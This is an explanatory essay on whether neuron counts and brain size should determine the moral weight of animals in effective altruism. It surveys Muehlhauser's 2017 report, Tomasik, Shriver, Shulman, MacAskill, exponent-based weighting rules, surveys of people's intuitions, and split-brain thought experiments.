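# Neuron Counts and Brain Size as Measures of Moral Weight in Effective Altruism

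## What is the claim, and does Muehlhauser's report make it?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how money or effort can do the most good. Many of its members give to both animal and human causes, so they have to compare the two. For example, they may need to decide how much it is worth to spare a hen an hour of pain when the same money could spare a person an hour of pain. One proposal is to count neurons, the cells that carry signals in a brain. Under this proposal, the more neurons a being has, the more it matters.

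A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Most people in this debate think a being qualifies if it has conscious experience, particularly *valenced experience*, which feels good or bad. *Moral weight* is how much a being's experience counts compared with a similar human experience, assuming the being is a moral patient. *Size weighting* gives more moral weight to beings with larger brains or more neurons. The rival view, *equality weighting*, gives every conscious individual the same weight regardless of brain size.

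*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a philosophy paper about valuing very large populations, considers size weighting as a possible objection to its own argument and grants that it may seem natural to anyone who thinks sentience grows with brain size. Weighting mammals in proportion to their number of cortical neurons gives the average non-human mammal a weight of about 0.00035, compared with 1 for a present-day human, and reduces the paper's estimate of one mammal population from 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to an effective 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

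The most common example compares humans with chickens. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on comparing species, gives the ratio as 390 to 1. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, an hour of pain in one person counts as much as an hour of comparable pain in 390 chickens, rather than in one chicken, as it would under equality weighting. So if a charity can help 390 hens for the price of helping one person, helping the hens does as much good as helping the person under neuron weighting, and 390 times as much under equality weighting.

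Adam Shriver, who wrote the group's analysis, names several people who have suggested neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight: the essayist Brian Tomasik, the philosopher William MacAskill, the blogger Scott Alexander, and the academics Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears. Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report is one of the best-known texts to list animals with their neuron counts, but Shriver was right to leave him out.

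### Two different discounts

Someone who cares half as much about a chicken's broken leg as about a person's might think there is a 50% chance that the chicken feels nothing, or might be sure that it feels pain but think the pain counts half as much. The first view is about the *probability of consciousness* and the second is about *moral weight*. A convincing scientific theory of consciousness could move the probability to nearly 0 or nearly 1 without changing the moral weight.

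Neuron counts could affect estimates of how likely an animal is to have experiences or of how much those experiences matter, and only the second use is size weighting. Someone who thinks a tiny nervous system is less likely to produce experience can still think that any experience it does produce matters as much as anyone's.

Tomasik (2009) wrote *Sentience and brain size* in May of that year for Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. He reported that several people had suggested to him that the capacity for suffering might vary roughly in proportion to brain size. This surprised him, because from the inside consciousness felt to him like something that is either on or off. But he thought the question was extremely important because of insects, and he made a rough calculation that treated the probability that they are sentient separately from the intensity of their suffering. He multiplied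 10<sup>18</sup> insects by a 0.1 probability of sentience, and then by 0.001 in case their suffering is a thousand times less intense than ours. The result was the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> humans, compared with roughly 10<sup>10</sup> actual humans.

He saw a problem with the last step. Nobody knows that the intensity ratio is 0.001, so one should spread one's belief over many possible ratios. If one gives even a 0.2 probability to insects suffering at least half as much as people, the average ratio is at least 0.1, a hundred times his original figure. The insects then come to at least 10<sup>16</sup> human equivalents. A small chance that size hardly matters therefore has more effect on the average than the discount for size does, and the same thing happens with Muehlhauser's numbers nine years later.

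In 2012 Tomasik added a note saying he was still uncertain, and in 2013 he wrote a long essay, *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, which sets out arguments for size weighting and for equality weighting. In it he calls himself "genuinely undecided", though he thinks neither view is right in its pure form. Shriver lists the essay as a suggestion in favour of neuron counts, which makes it sound firmer than it is.

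### What the 2017 report does with neurons

The next long treatment came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It wanted to know which animals its grants should try to help, and asked Muehlhauser, a staff member, to investigate. Tomasik was among those who commented on his drafts. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) asks which beings are moral patients, but examines only one criterion in depth, whether they have subjective experience.

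He found no theory of consciousness good enough to settle the matter. So he fell back on guesses that lean on no particular theory, and then tried to say what was driving them. He came up with four factors:

- how long ago the animal and humans last shared an ancestor,
- how closely its brain anatomy resembles ours,
- how sophisticated its behaviour seems to be,
- its total "processing power", meaning its neurons, and perhaps especially those in the pallium (the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals).

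He calls every one of these very weak evidence.

Muehlhauser gives two reasons for the neuron factor. A brain with more processing power is probably running a greater variety of computations, some of which might be conscious. And if consciousness appears only once a brain passes some threshold of repeated, recursive or "integrated" computation, a bigger brain is more likely to have passed it. Both reasons are about whether there is any experience at all. On the first, a greater variety of computations means more chances that at least one is conscious. On the second, neurons beyond the threshold add nothing. Neither reason implies that a conscious brain with twice the neurons feels twice as much, and weighting by size would take a further argument that Muehlhauser does not offer.

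These are his neuron counts and his probabilities:

| Animal | Neurons | Probability it is conscious | Probability it is conscious in a way he morally cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86 billion | >99% | >99% |
| Chimpanzees | ~28 billion (estimate) | 85% | 90% |
| Cows | ~10 billion (rough guess) | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | ~221 million | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | ~12 million (rough guess) | 60% | 70% |
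| Common fruit flies | 120,000 | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crabs | ~100,000 (rough guess) | 7% | 20% |

The numbers in the last column are also probabilities, not moral weights. They are higher because Muehlhauser suspects that the kind of consciousness he would care about on reflection is a slightly broader category than consciousness as defined by the human example.

The report's neuron counts are less certain than they look. As far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had counted the neurons of a chimpanzee or a cow. An earlier version of the report gave the chimpanzee 6 billion neurons, less than a quarter of the later figure. He estimated the trout's count by scaling down the chicken's by brain mass, which he admits is unrealistic, and he used the lobster's count for the crab.

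Muehlhauser says he first generated the probabilities by intuition, then reflected on what seemed to be influencing him, and then filled in the table of factors. He adjusted the probabilities slightly after seeing the table, but he did not calculate them from the factors or use a formula with neuron count as an input. He also says he does not think the report argues for the probabilities.

Muehlhauser's probabilities of consciousness do not fall in proportion to neuron counts. Between chimpanzees and trout, the neuron count falls more than 2,000-fold, while the probability falls from 85% to 60%. Between trout and fruit flies, the count falls 100-fold and the probability falls from 60% to 10%. We can't tell how much of that second drop is due to neurons, because flies also score worse than trout on the other three factors. For chickens, Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether they are conscious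 multiplies their expected importance by 0.7, whereas weighting by neurons would multiply it by about 0.0026.

Muehlhauser uses neuron counts most directly in a rule of thumb for setting a minimum probability that an animal is conscious. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and he finds it hard to imagine how so few could support consciousness, at least if consciousness is fairly complicated. He finds it more plausible that a crab's 100,000 could. He concludes that he can hardly justify a probability below 5% for any creature with at least a couple of orders of magnitude more neurons than the worm, or about 30,000 and up. He also sets a ceiling of 95% for any non-human species, including chimpanzees. The 5% floor keeps people from dismissing animals with very small brains, but it leaves open how much a fly's pain would matter if it felt any.

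Another figure in the report is a reason to be cautious about relying on raw neuron counts. In a table of features that might indicate consciousness, Muehlhauser puts the nervous system of the human gut at 400 million neurons. That is nearly twice as many as a chicken has in its brain, yet most people assume the gut feels nothing.

Muehlhauser says very little about moral weight in the report because he puts the question outside its scope and leaves it for later. He does warn that the animals on his list, if conscious, could differ in moral weight by several orders of magnitude. He also suspects that the arthropods (the flies and crabs) would fall several orders of magnitude below most mammals, but he calls this a hunch and adds that he has not thought much about moral weight. This hunch is the only possible support for size weighting in the report, and Muehlhauser bases it on a list of candidate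 dimensions of moral concern in an appendix, not on the neuron table.

The immediate result of Muehlhauser's report was more money for animals with small brains, which is some evidence of how the report worked in practice. Muehlhauser had hoped to find a place in the animal family tree where the probability of consciousness falls sharply, but he did not find one, so he saw little ground for treating fish very differently from chickens. He also raised his own estimate of the probability that fruit flies are conscious, from perhaps under 5% to 10%. In a public question session in June 2017, he said Open Philanthropy had been undecided about fish welfare before his investigation and had since recommended more than $1 million in grants for it. He cautioned that the question of moral weight might yet undermine the case for those grants.

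### The 2018 post on moral weight

Muehlhauser took up the postponed question the following year in a blog post, *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*. He adapted it from internal notes and says it doesn't give his endorsed views or the funder's. For simplicity, he assumes that only the moment-by-moment character of conscious experience matters. The question then becomes roughly how much 10 seconds of a typical person's experience of an injury matters compared with 10 seconds of a typical trout's experience of the same injury.

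He considers three features of experience that might affect the answer, and neuron count is not one of them.

The first is *clock speed*. A hummingbird reacts to some things much faster than a person can. If its conscious experience is also faster, it may have more moments of experience per minute. A minute of its pleasure would be worth three of ours if its experience ran at three times human speed. Smaller animals probably have higher clock speeds in general, because short limbs swing faster than long ones and an animal gains little from a brain that reacts much faster than its body can move.

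The next factor is *unity*, the degree to which experiences belong together in a single mind. Muehlhauser borrows a distinction from the philosopher Tim Bayne between experiences that share one subject, experiences whose contents the brain binds into whole objects, and experiences that feel joined. Muehlhauser doubts that many people would care about the binding of contents, since some brain-damaged patients cannot recognise objects by sight and nobody thinks their experience matters less. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks animal experience is radically less unified than ours, and gives this as a major reason for granting most animals little moral weight.

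The last is plain *intensity*. Muehlhauser guesses that he would accept about 10 seconds of the worst pain he has ever felt to avoid about two months of the mildest discomfort. If that trade is roughly even, the worst pain is about 500,000 times as bad per second as the mildest discomfort, even within one human life. If intensity differs between species by a similar amount, their moral weights could differ by many orders of magnitude.

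He then gives 80% prediction intervals that someone with such intuitions might arrive at, with humans fixed at 1. The second column below comes from dividing the neuron counts in his 2017 report.

| Animal | Neurons as a fraction of the human count | Low end of range | High end of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 0.33 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Pigs | (no count in the report) | 0.0005 | 3.5 |
| Cows | 0.12 | 0.0001 | 5 |
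| Chickens | 0.0026 | 0.00005 | 10 |
| Rainbow trout | 0.00014 | 0.00001 | 13 |
| Fruit flies | 0.0000014 | 0.000001 | 20 |

The low ends fall steadily from chimpanzees to flies, which looks a little like size weighting, but they do not fall in proportion to neuron counts. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person, and its low end is one thousandth. For cows, the low end is over 1,000 times smaller than the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a person's. It is about 50 times smaller for chickens and about 14 times smaller for trout, and the two figures are nearly equal only for the fruit fly. From chimpanzees to flies, the neuron count falls by a factor of more than 200,000 and the low end by a factor of 1,000. Muehlhauser offers a possible explanation for the low ends, which is that intensity might drop dramatically in brains that are less complex and flexible. This idea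 is related to size weighting, but complexity is not the same as the number of neurons.

The high ends go the other way, rising from 2 for a chimpanzee to 20 for a fly. This is partly because small animals may have a faster clock speed and so experience more in a minute. Simpler animals might also feel things more intensely, for instance because they have no verbal thoughts to distract them. Disunity can also raise an animal's weight, contrary to Dennett's view. Someone who thinks a patient with surgically divided brain hemispheres has two conscious minds might give that patient roughly double weight, and could reason the same way about a loosely unified animal.

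Muehlhauser warns against multiplying these numbers by a probability of consciousness and treating the product as an animal's expected importance. Doing so runs into the *two-envelope problem*, in which the average depends on which species is used as the unit. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to be worth 0.01 humans or 1 human. If the unit is a human, the average chicken is worth about 0.5 humans. If the unit is a chicken, the average human is worth 50.5 chickens, so a chicken is worth about 0.02 humans. The same beliefs give answers that differ 25-fold. The difference grows as the range widens, and the fruit fly's range covers a factor of 20 million.

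## Do more neurons give a mind greater moral weight, and how much greater?

Muehlhauser gave no reason to think that a conscious brain feels more if it is bigger. Several other writers have tried to supply one.

### Extra abilities and intelligence

Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on effective altruism, imagines a Mouse and a Mouse+, which has the Mouse's brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the Mouse can and much more. If the extra abilities are worth anything, Mouse+ matters more than the Mouse. Tomasik calls this a "dominance argument", by analogy with game theory, where one strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better.

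Whether the argument works depends on what the extra machinery does. If it gives Mouse+ sharper eyesight, a trodden tail may still hurt Mouse+ just as much as it hurts the Mouse. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, describes two people who enjoy blueberries equally, although one can detect far subtler differences in taste and texture. If only pleasure and pain matter, the finer palate adds no moral weight. Some extra machinery might even reduce suffering, as when a patient takes comfort from knowing that the pain will soon be over. Mouse+ would then suffer less than the Mouse from the same injury.

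In a related argument, Tomasik thinks of consciousness as a label that people apply to systems that learn, remember, combine information, model themselves and so on. A mind's degree of consciousness is then roughly the sum of these abilities, and a more complex brain has more of most of them. Similarly, he says, General Electric is in a sense "more of a company" than a two-person startup because more goes on in it. If consciousness instead depends on a single crucial ingredient, its degree is either 0 or 1, and brain size affects only the probability that a mind is conscious.

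The problem with the sum is that someone has to choose which abilities to include and how much each one counts. Tomasik accepts this because he thinks the question has no right answer beyond what people find they care about. But a sum that gives most weight to memory and planning will heavily favour humans, while one that gives most weight to the ability to feel pain may not.

People connect neuron counts with intelligence more often than with any other ability. Some argue that more neurons make an animal more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals matter more. Shriver doubts both steps. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans. He thinks intelligence probably depends on how much information a brain can process in a given time, and so also on the connections between neurons, the distances between them and how often they fire. Some of these factors favour small brains.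 Bees have about a million neurons, yet they play and can recognise by one sense an object they know from another.

The second step looks weaker still. Hardly anyone thinks a child's pain matters less than an adult's because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Tomasik adds that men have slightly bigger brains than women on average, and nobody takes that as a reason to give men's pain more weight. A defender of size weighting can reply that the differences between people are small and that treating everyone as equal prevents a great deal of harm. This reply is reasonable for brain size but less convincing for severe intellectual disability, where the difference in ability is large and most people still want to count the pain in full.

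### More neurons behind the same feeling

A better argument is based only on the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and pain. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne wrote in 2005 that people presumably have a much greater capacity for both than mice do, since they have more of the relevant neurons, neurotransmitters and receptors. Tomasik writes that humans have about 1,000 times as many neurons as rodents, and that human "hedonic hotspots", small regions that generate pleasure, are also about 1,000 times as large (a cubic centimetre compared with a cubic millimetre).

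This argument assumes that more tissue produces a stronger feeling. Shriver looked for evidence in studies of humans, who can report how much something hurts, and found mixed results. In one study, 20 minutes of painful stimulation over eight days increased the volume of grey matter in several brain regions. In another, people with a thicker cortex in a region that handles touch were more sensitive to heat and cold pain. But in people with chronic pain, researchers most often find that regions associated with pain have shrunk.

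The amount of brain activity is not a simple measure either. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to tell from a brain scan whether someone was in acute pain, and it was right more than 90% of the time. It had to use both increases and decreases in activity in different parts of the brain. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield has suggested that consciousness grows gradually as larger groups of neurons act together. These groups shrink in sleep and under anaesthesia, but by her account they also shrink in the cortex during sexual arousal and drug use, when feelings can be very intense.

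The human studies can't settle whether Vallentyne's assumption holds between species, because people's brains differ from one another far less than they differ from a mouse's. Comparing people whose cortex is slightly thicker or thinner in one area reveals little about the effect of having 1,000 times as many neurons. The assumption might still be true between species, but nobody has much direct evidence for it.

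Shriver also has a thought experiment against valuing neurons in themselves. Replacing one connection in a network of eight neurons with a chain of five more, each of which always makes the next one fire, gives the network 62.5% more neurons but doesn't change what it does. It would be strange if the network now mattered 62.5% more. Shriver grants that evolution and brain development tend to get rid of useless neurons, so real brains probably contain few chains like this. Neuron counts might still be a rough guide to how much processing an animal's brain does, even if neurons are worth nothing in themselves.

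### Harry the Human and Sam the Snail

Tomasik's main argument for equality weighting is that a signal matters relative to everything else in the same mind. In his example, Harry the Human is doing jumping jacks to music when his knee starts to hurt. His nervous system sends 500 "ouch" signals, and the music and exercise produce 500 "I like this" signals, so he wonders whether to stop. A minute later the "ouch" signals fall to 50, and he decides that his knee is fine. Sam the Snail is moving towards something he finds attractive, with 5 "I like this" signals, when an experimenter's shock produces 50 "ouch" signals and he recoils at once. Both animals have 50 pain signals, but Harry barely notices his, while Sam's may be some of the worst pain he has felt in a long time.

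Carl Shulman, who has written a lot about the moral weight of different minds, disagreed. If all Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, he could still choose what to eat and where to go, losing only the finest gradations. But he would remember his earlier experiences as stronger, richer and more important. Behaviour can therefore stay much the same while the amount of feeling changes. Tomasik answered that Sam would also remember his old feelings as stronger if his were turned down. Each animal can compare its present feelings only with its own past ones. If that is right, the exchange leaves open whether Harry's 50 signals feel like more than Sam's, less or the same.

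Shriver reports that the philosopher Tatjana Višak uses an evolutionary argument to reach a similar view. Feelings seem to reflect how good or bad an animal's situation is for its fitness, compared with its other options. A beetle and a person in mortal danger are each doing as badly as a member of their species can, so they feel equally bad unless their brains represent this in dramatically different ways.

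Taken to an extreme, this reasoning gives absurd results. A branch predictor is a circuit in a computer chip that predicts which way an if-then instruction will go, so the chip can start work early. One could describe it as a tiny agent with one goal, at which it either succeeds or fails completely. Each wrong prediction would then be the worst thing that can happen to it, and would matter as much as the worst thing that can happen to a zebra. Tomasik considers giving equal weight only to agents above some minimum complexity, but then a tiny difference at the boundary would take an agent from no weight to full weight. He prefers a weight that rises gradually, and leans towards caring both about brain size and about each individual as an agent.

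Shriver also takes a middle position. He thinks neuron counts should be one of several inputs to an estimate of moral weight, along with evidence of particular capacities such as kinds of learning and memory. He would still prefer weighting animals by neuron count to the usual practice in economics, which gives their welfare no weight of its own.

### How steeply weight should rise

If neurons count for something, the next question is how much. Most proposals fit a simple rule:

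weight = (n ÷ n<sub>human</sub>)<sup>α</sup>

Here n is the animal's neuron count, n<sub>human</sub> is the human count, and the exponent α sets how steeply weight rises. An exponent of 0 is equality weighting, and an exponent of 1 makes weight proportional to neurons. Values in between give diminishing returns, and values above 1 make weight rise faster than the neuron count. The table shows how many animals equal one human, taking 86 billion neurons for a human, 3 billion for a cow, 220 million for a chicken and 100,000 for a small insect. (The cow figure is an extrapolation from related animals, and Muehlhauser's guess was 10 billion.)

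| Exponent (α) | Cows per human | Chickens per human | Insects per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 11 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 20 | 930 |
| 1 | 29 | 390 | 860,000 |
| 2 | 820 | 150,000 | 740 billion |

Tomasik suggests an exponent of 2/5. A human has about 10<sup>5</sup> times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that a human matters at most 10<sup>2</sup> times as much, and (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>2/5</sup> = 10<sup>2</sup>. Because he says "at most", 2/5 is strictly an upper limit. Someone who thought the human mattered 1,000 times as much would get 3/5 from the same calculation.

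He does have reasons for thinking that small brains deserve more weight per neuron:

- A human brain probably devotes a larger share of its neurons to things other than pain, so total counts exaggerate the difference in the neurons that matter.
- Insects have had to evolve compact, efficient brains, while human brains probably carry a lot of evolutionary "legacy code". Tomasik compares the software in a hearing aid with the software in a supercomputer.
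- Large brains repeat the same circuits many times, which adds precision and storage but few new kinds of behaviour. By one count, honeybee workers have 59 distinct behaviours, De Brazza monkeys have 44 and North American moose have 22.

These all point to an exponent below 1, but none of them picks out 2/5.

### The problem of insects

MacAskill once favoured an even flatter curve. In a 2015 Reddit Q&A, someone asked whether he would rather save one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses. He chose the horses because his best guess was that moral weight goes with the logarithm of neural mass, which rises very slowly. He soon realised that this fitted his intuitions badly for animals with very small brains, such as insects.

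Another flaw of logarithms is that the answer depends on the unit. If we count neurons, a chicken gets about 76% of a human's moral weight. If we weigh brains in grams, a chicken with a 3-gram brain gets about 15%, and an insect gets a negative moral weight because its brain weighs less than a gram. The power rule avoids this problem because it uses only ratios.

Shulman used MacAskill's answer to test three possible curves, with one insect as the unit:

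| Animal | Neurons | Linear | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chickens | 200 million | 2,000 | 44.7 | 1.66 |
| Cattle | 3 billion | 30,000 | 173 | 1.90 |

His original table mistakenly gives 4.48 for cattle in the last column. The correct figure is 1.90, which comes from dividing the logarithms of the two neuron counts, 9.48 and 5. Subtracting them gives 4.48.

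People had usually proposed square roots or logarithms to give cattle and pigs somewhat more weight than chickens. Shulman pointed out that the same curves give enormous weight to insects. He thought there were probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal, and most farmed land animals are chickens. Suppose there are 200,000 insects per chicken. Under linear weighting, a chicken equals 2,000 insects, so the insects outweigh it 100 to 1. Under square roots they outweigh it about 4,500 to 1, and under logarithms about 120,000 to 1. Even with only a 20% chance that insects can suffer, they still outweigh the chicken 20 to 1 under linear weighting. Without that discount, the chicken outweighs the insects only if the exponent on neuron count is above about 1.6.

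Vasco Grilo, who writes on the EA Forum, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after adding mites, springtails and nematode worms. He estimated that, even with an exponent of 1, food production affects the welfare of soil animals far more than that of farmed animals, by a factor of 44 for shrimp and about 36,000 for milk. It is much less clear whether the effect is good or bad. Farmland holds fewer soil animals than the land it replaces, which is an improvement only if their lives are bad, as Grilo guesses.

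By 2022 MacAskill had moved to linear weighting. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022) describes how he used it in his book *What We Owe the Future* as a rough way to allow for differences in capacity for wellbeing. Humans then outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by 30 to 1. Switching from logarithmic to linear weighting cuts a chicken's weight relative to a human's about 300-fold if one counts neurons. MacAskill offered the method tentatively, and in a draft that Shriver quotes he said it was unclear whether it gives human experience too much weight or too little. Wild animals are a problem for this method too, because it makes wild fish outweigh humans 17 to 1.

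Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Public Policy, Consequentialism, the Environment, and Nonhuman Animals*, want governments to include animals in cost-benefit analysis. They propose multiplying each animal's capacity for wellbeing by its quality of life and lifespan, and estimating that capacity by raising some measurable quantity to an exponent. They use neuron counts as an "overly simplistic illustration" of such a quantity. With an exponent of 1, a year of human life is worth about 344 years of mammal life. With an exponent of 2, it is worth almost 120,000. An exponent well above 1 would make insects negligible. Their companion chapter, *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, compares the use of neuron counts to economists' use of consumption as an imperfect stand-in for human wellbeing. They think neuron counts may be good enough for crude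 global analyses that lump species into groups such as "mammals" and "insects", but that finer comparisons need better measures.

Budolfson and Spears try no exponent below 1, which leaves out Tomasik's proposal and equality weighting, although they say their estimates appear to cover much of the range of principled views. They support an exponent of 2 by saying that it arguably matches how most people value animals, and that it stops insects from dominating climate policy. Both reasons concern whether the results are acceptable, and neither explains why doubling the neurons should quadruple the capacity for wellbeing.

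One direct argument for faster-than-linear growth is that a single neuron on its own presumably feels nothing, so a brain must be worth more than its neurons taken separately. This shows that value rises faster than the neuron count somewhere, but that could happen well below the size of an insect's brain. Another argument is that connections matter more than neurons. If every neuron could connect to every other, doubling the neurons would roughly quadruple the possible connections, giving an exponent of 2. But a human neuron has only about 7,000 connections on average. Unless that number rises with brain size, actual connections grow only in proportion to neurons.

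### Finding the exponent from surveys and estimates

Another approach is to ask people how much they value different animals and see which exponent fits. Alexander (2019), in *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals*, asked 50 Tumblr users who thought animals had moral value how many of each animal equal one human. He compared the median answers with cortical neuron counts. A reader using the name Tibbar then put similar questions to 263 paid respondents on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

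| Animal | Number with as many cortical neurons as one human | Alexander's median | Tibbar's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 25 |
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 60 |

The answers in Alexander's survey for pigs, cows and chickens imply an exponent close to 1. The answers in Tibbar's survey for the same animals and the lobster imply exponents between about 0.3 and 0.6. Neither survey is very good. Tibbar paid three cents a response, and when he kept only the half of his respondents whose answers varied most between species, the figure for chickens rose from 25 to 200. In *Partial Retraction Of Post On Animal Value And Neural Number*, Alexander reported that 80% of his sample already knew the argument for eating beef rather than chicken, so their answers are poor evidence of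 a universal intuition.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about moral weight. Shriver points out that people also find chimpanzees cuter than pigs, pigs cuter than chickens, and chickens cuter than shrimp.

Grilo instead fitted the rule to Rethink Priorities' expert estimates of various species' *welfare ranges*, the difference between the best and the worst an animal can fare per unit of time. An exponent of 0.188 explains 78.6% of the variation in these estimates. At that exponent, an animal needs about 209,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the welfare range. Grilo's own best guess for the exponent is 0.5, which gives a chicken about 5% of a human's welfare range and a shrimp about 0.1%. The good fit at 0.188 does not show that neuron counts cause the differences in welfare range, since Rethink Priorities drew on many other indicators.

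Those indicators may also have a problem. An animal that faces complicated choices probably needs to distinguish many levels of pain and pleasure, but *The acuity problem*, an EA Forum post from August 2026, argues that this is weak evidence of how bad its worst pain is. For example, an ant with only two levels of pain might feel both mild hunger and the fear of drowning at level 1, so it may risk its life for a leaf floating on a puddle when hungry. Evolution could fix this by adding a level 1.5 between the existing two or a level 3 above them. Both changes would let the ant make better choices, but only the second would widen its welfare range.

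The post discusses some reasons to expect finer distinctions to come with a wider range of intensity, but describes them as weak. One is that needlessly severe pain might distract a simple animal from its other needs. The post adds that even if the two do tend to go together, nobody knows whether the relationship is proportional, logarithmic or something else. This uncertainty counts equally against confident claims that simple animals feel less and that they feel as much.

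The uncertainty affects decisions about where to give. The post cites a 2025 calculation that donors should help farmed insects rather than chickens if a chicken's welfare range is less than about 8.5 times an insect's. If a chicken has 2,000 times as many neurons as an insect, the break-even exponent is about 0.28. With Grilo's preferred exponent of 0.5, the chicken's range is 45 times the insect's, so donors should help chickens. With the exponent that best fits Rethink Priorities' estimates, it is only about 4 times the insect's, so they should help insects.

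## Does a large brain hold as much experience as many small ones?

Most of the arguments so far assume that each brain has one mind, which may feel more if the brain has more neurons. Another argument for size weighting is that a big brain is worth several small ones, either because someone could in principle divide it into them or because it already contains them.

### Splitting a mind in two

Tomasik explains how a thought experiment could support size weighting. A computer made of copper wires runs a conscious digital mind. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire and component, so that current can no longer cross from one side to the other. Both halves go on running the same program. Adding the insulation seems too small a change to create any new experience, yet two thinner computers now run the mind. Each must therefore be worth half as much as the original.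 Since the original differs from each half only in size, its worth must depend on its size.

Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. He first argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. Otherwise, torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of their brain were already in the same pain elsewhere, and an infinite universe would almost certainly contain such a copy. On this view, there is one mind before the insulation goes in and there are two once the halves are far apart.

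Bostrom then argues that the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in, because the halves are already working independently by the time they move apart. Before the insulation is added, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards the halves are "counterfactually unlinked", meaning each would respond to its own inputs whatever happened in the other.

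If Bostrom is right, the insulation doubles the amount of experience, and thick wires never produced more experience than thin ones. The argument for size weighting assumes that the split creates no new experience, which he rejects. He also imagines doubling every component but merging each pair's outputs immediately. This adds no experience, because a single component does far too little to support any. The result fits Shriver's point that neurons add no moral weight if they don't change what a network does.

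Tomasik describes a surgical version of the case, in which a mad scientist removes half of your brain, puts it in the body of someone who has died, and rewires both halves until two people can live and act in the world. The law would give them two votes and two sets of government payments. Tomasik suspects that most people would also think the two deserve more moral concern than the original person did, though perhaps not exactly twice as much.

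He lists this among his arguments for equality weighting, since each person has half the neurons but a full person's claims. A supporter of size weighting can draw the opposite conclusion from the same case. The scientist added no brain tissue, so if the two half-brained people together matter twice as much as one of them, the whole brain must have mattered that much before the cut. But the scientist did add a second body, which brings a second set of friendships, family ties and work. And if only experience matters, the question is still whether the cut creates a second stream of it.

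### Split-brain patients

In the second half of the twentieth century, surgeons treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. The patients seem almost unchanged in daily life, but experiments can reveal a division between the hemispheres. If researchers show the word TAXABLE so that the left hemisphere receives only TAX and the right receives only ABLE, the patient says "TAX" while the left hand writes "ABLE".

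Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, concludes that split-brain patients have more than one conscious mind. Joe Gottlieb, who studied the question for Rethink Priorities, puts the chance of this at no more than 10%. He says Schechter infers that the hemispheres' experiences are not felt together because the patient can't report or reason about them together. Gottlieb finds this inference contentious, because two experiences might be felt together even when nobody can report them together.

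Trammell (2024) reports in *Experience size* that Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on moral weight, thinks that if a split-brain patient has two minds, putting the patient's arms in an ice bath is about 1.98 times as bad as doing the same to someone with an intact brain. Fischer thinks each mind can still suffer almost as intensely as the original, losing perhaps 1% because some sophisticated kinds of pain may need both hemispheres. Trammell guesses that it is 0.99 times as bad.

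The disagreement is about whether experiences have a size as well as an intensity. For example, opening a second eye widens what you see without shrinking what the first eye saw. Similarly, two aching arms are worse than one, even if neither hurts more than the first did alone. Trammell thinks each hemisphere of a split-brain patient feels only one arm, so each mind has about half as much pain as an intact person would. He also finds it suspicious that cutting a brain should create value, since further cutting would eventually leave a pile of neurons with no value.

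This supports size weighting without requiring extra minds inside an intact brain. But it assumes that extra neurons make an experience bigger, and they may only make it sharper. *Experience size* itself distinguishes laser surgery that sharpens someone's sight from an operation that restores sight to a blind eye, and only the second enlarges the visual field. A chicken has eyes on the sides of its head and can see more of its surroundings at once than a person can, though a person has 390 times as many neurons. So the size of an experience may vary between species without following neuron count.

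### Joining brains together

In the reverse case, where separate conscious brains become one, Shulman guesses that the combined mind would have at least roughly the moral weight of all the separate minds together. A brain made from N equal brains would then count at least about N times as much as each of them. This assumes that joining minds loses nothing of value.

Michael St. Jules, who later worked on the question at Rethink Priorities, pointed out that evolution would change such a brain. Suppose N copies of a brain receive the same inputs and control the same body. If each feels as much pain as the original, there is N times as much pain, but the body also receives N times the signal and overreacts. Evolution could correct this by making each copy feel less, making the body respond less to each unit of feeling, or both. The total pain could fall to that of a single brain if the copies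 feel less, but it stays N times as large if only the body's response changes.

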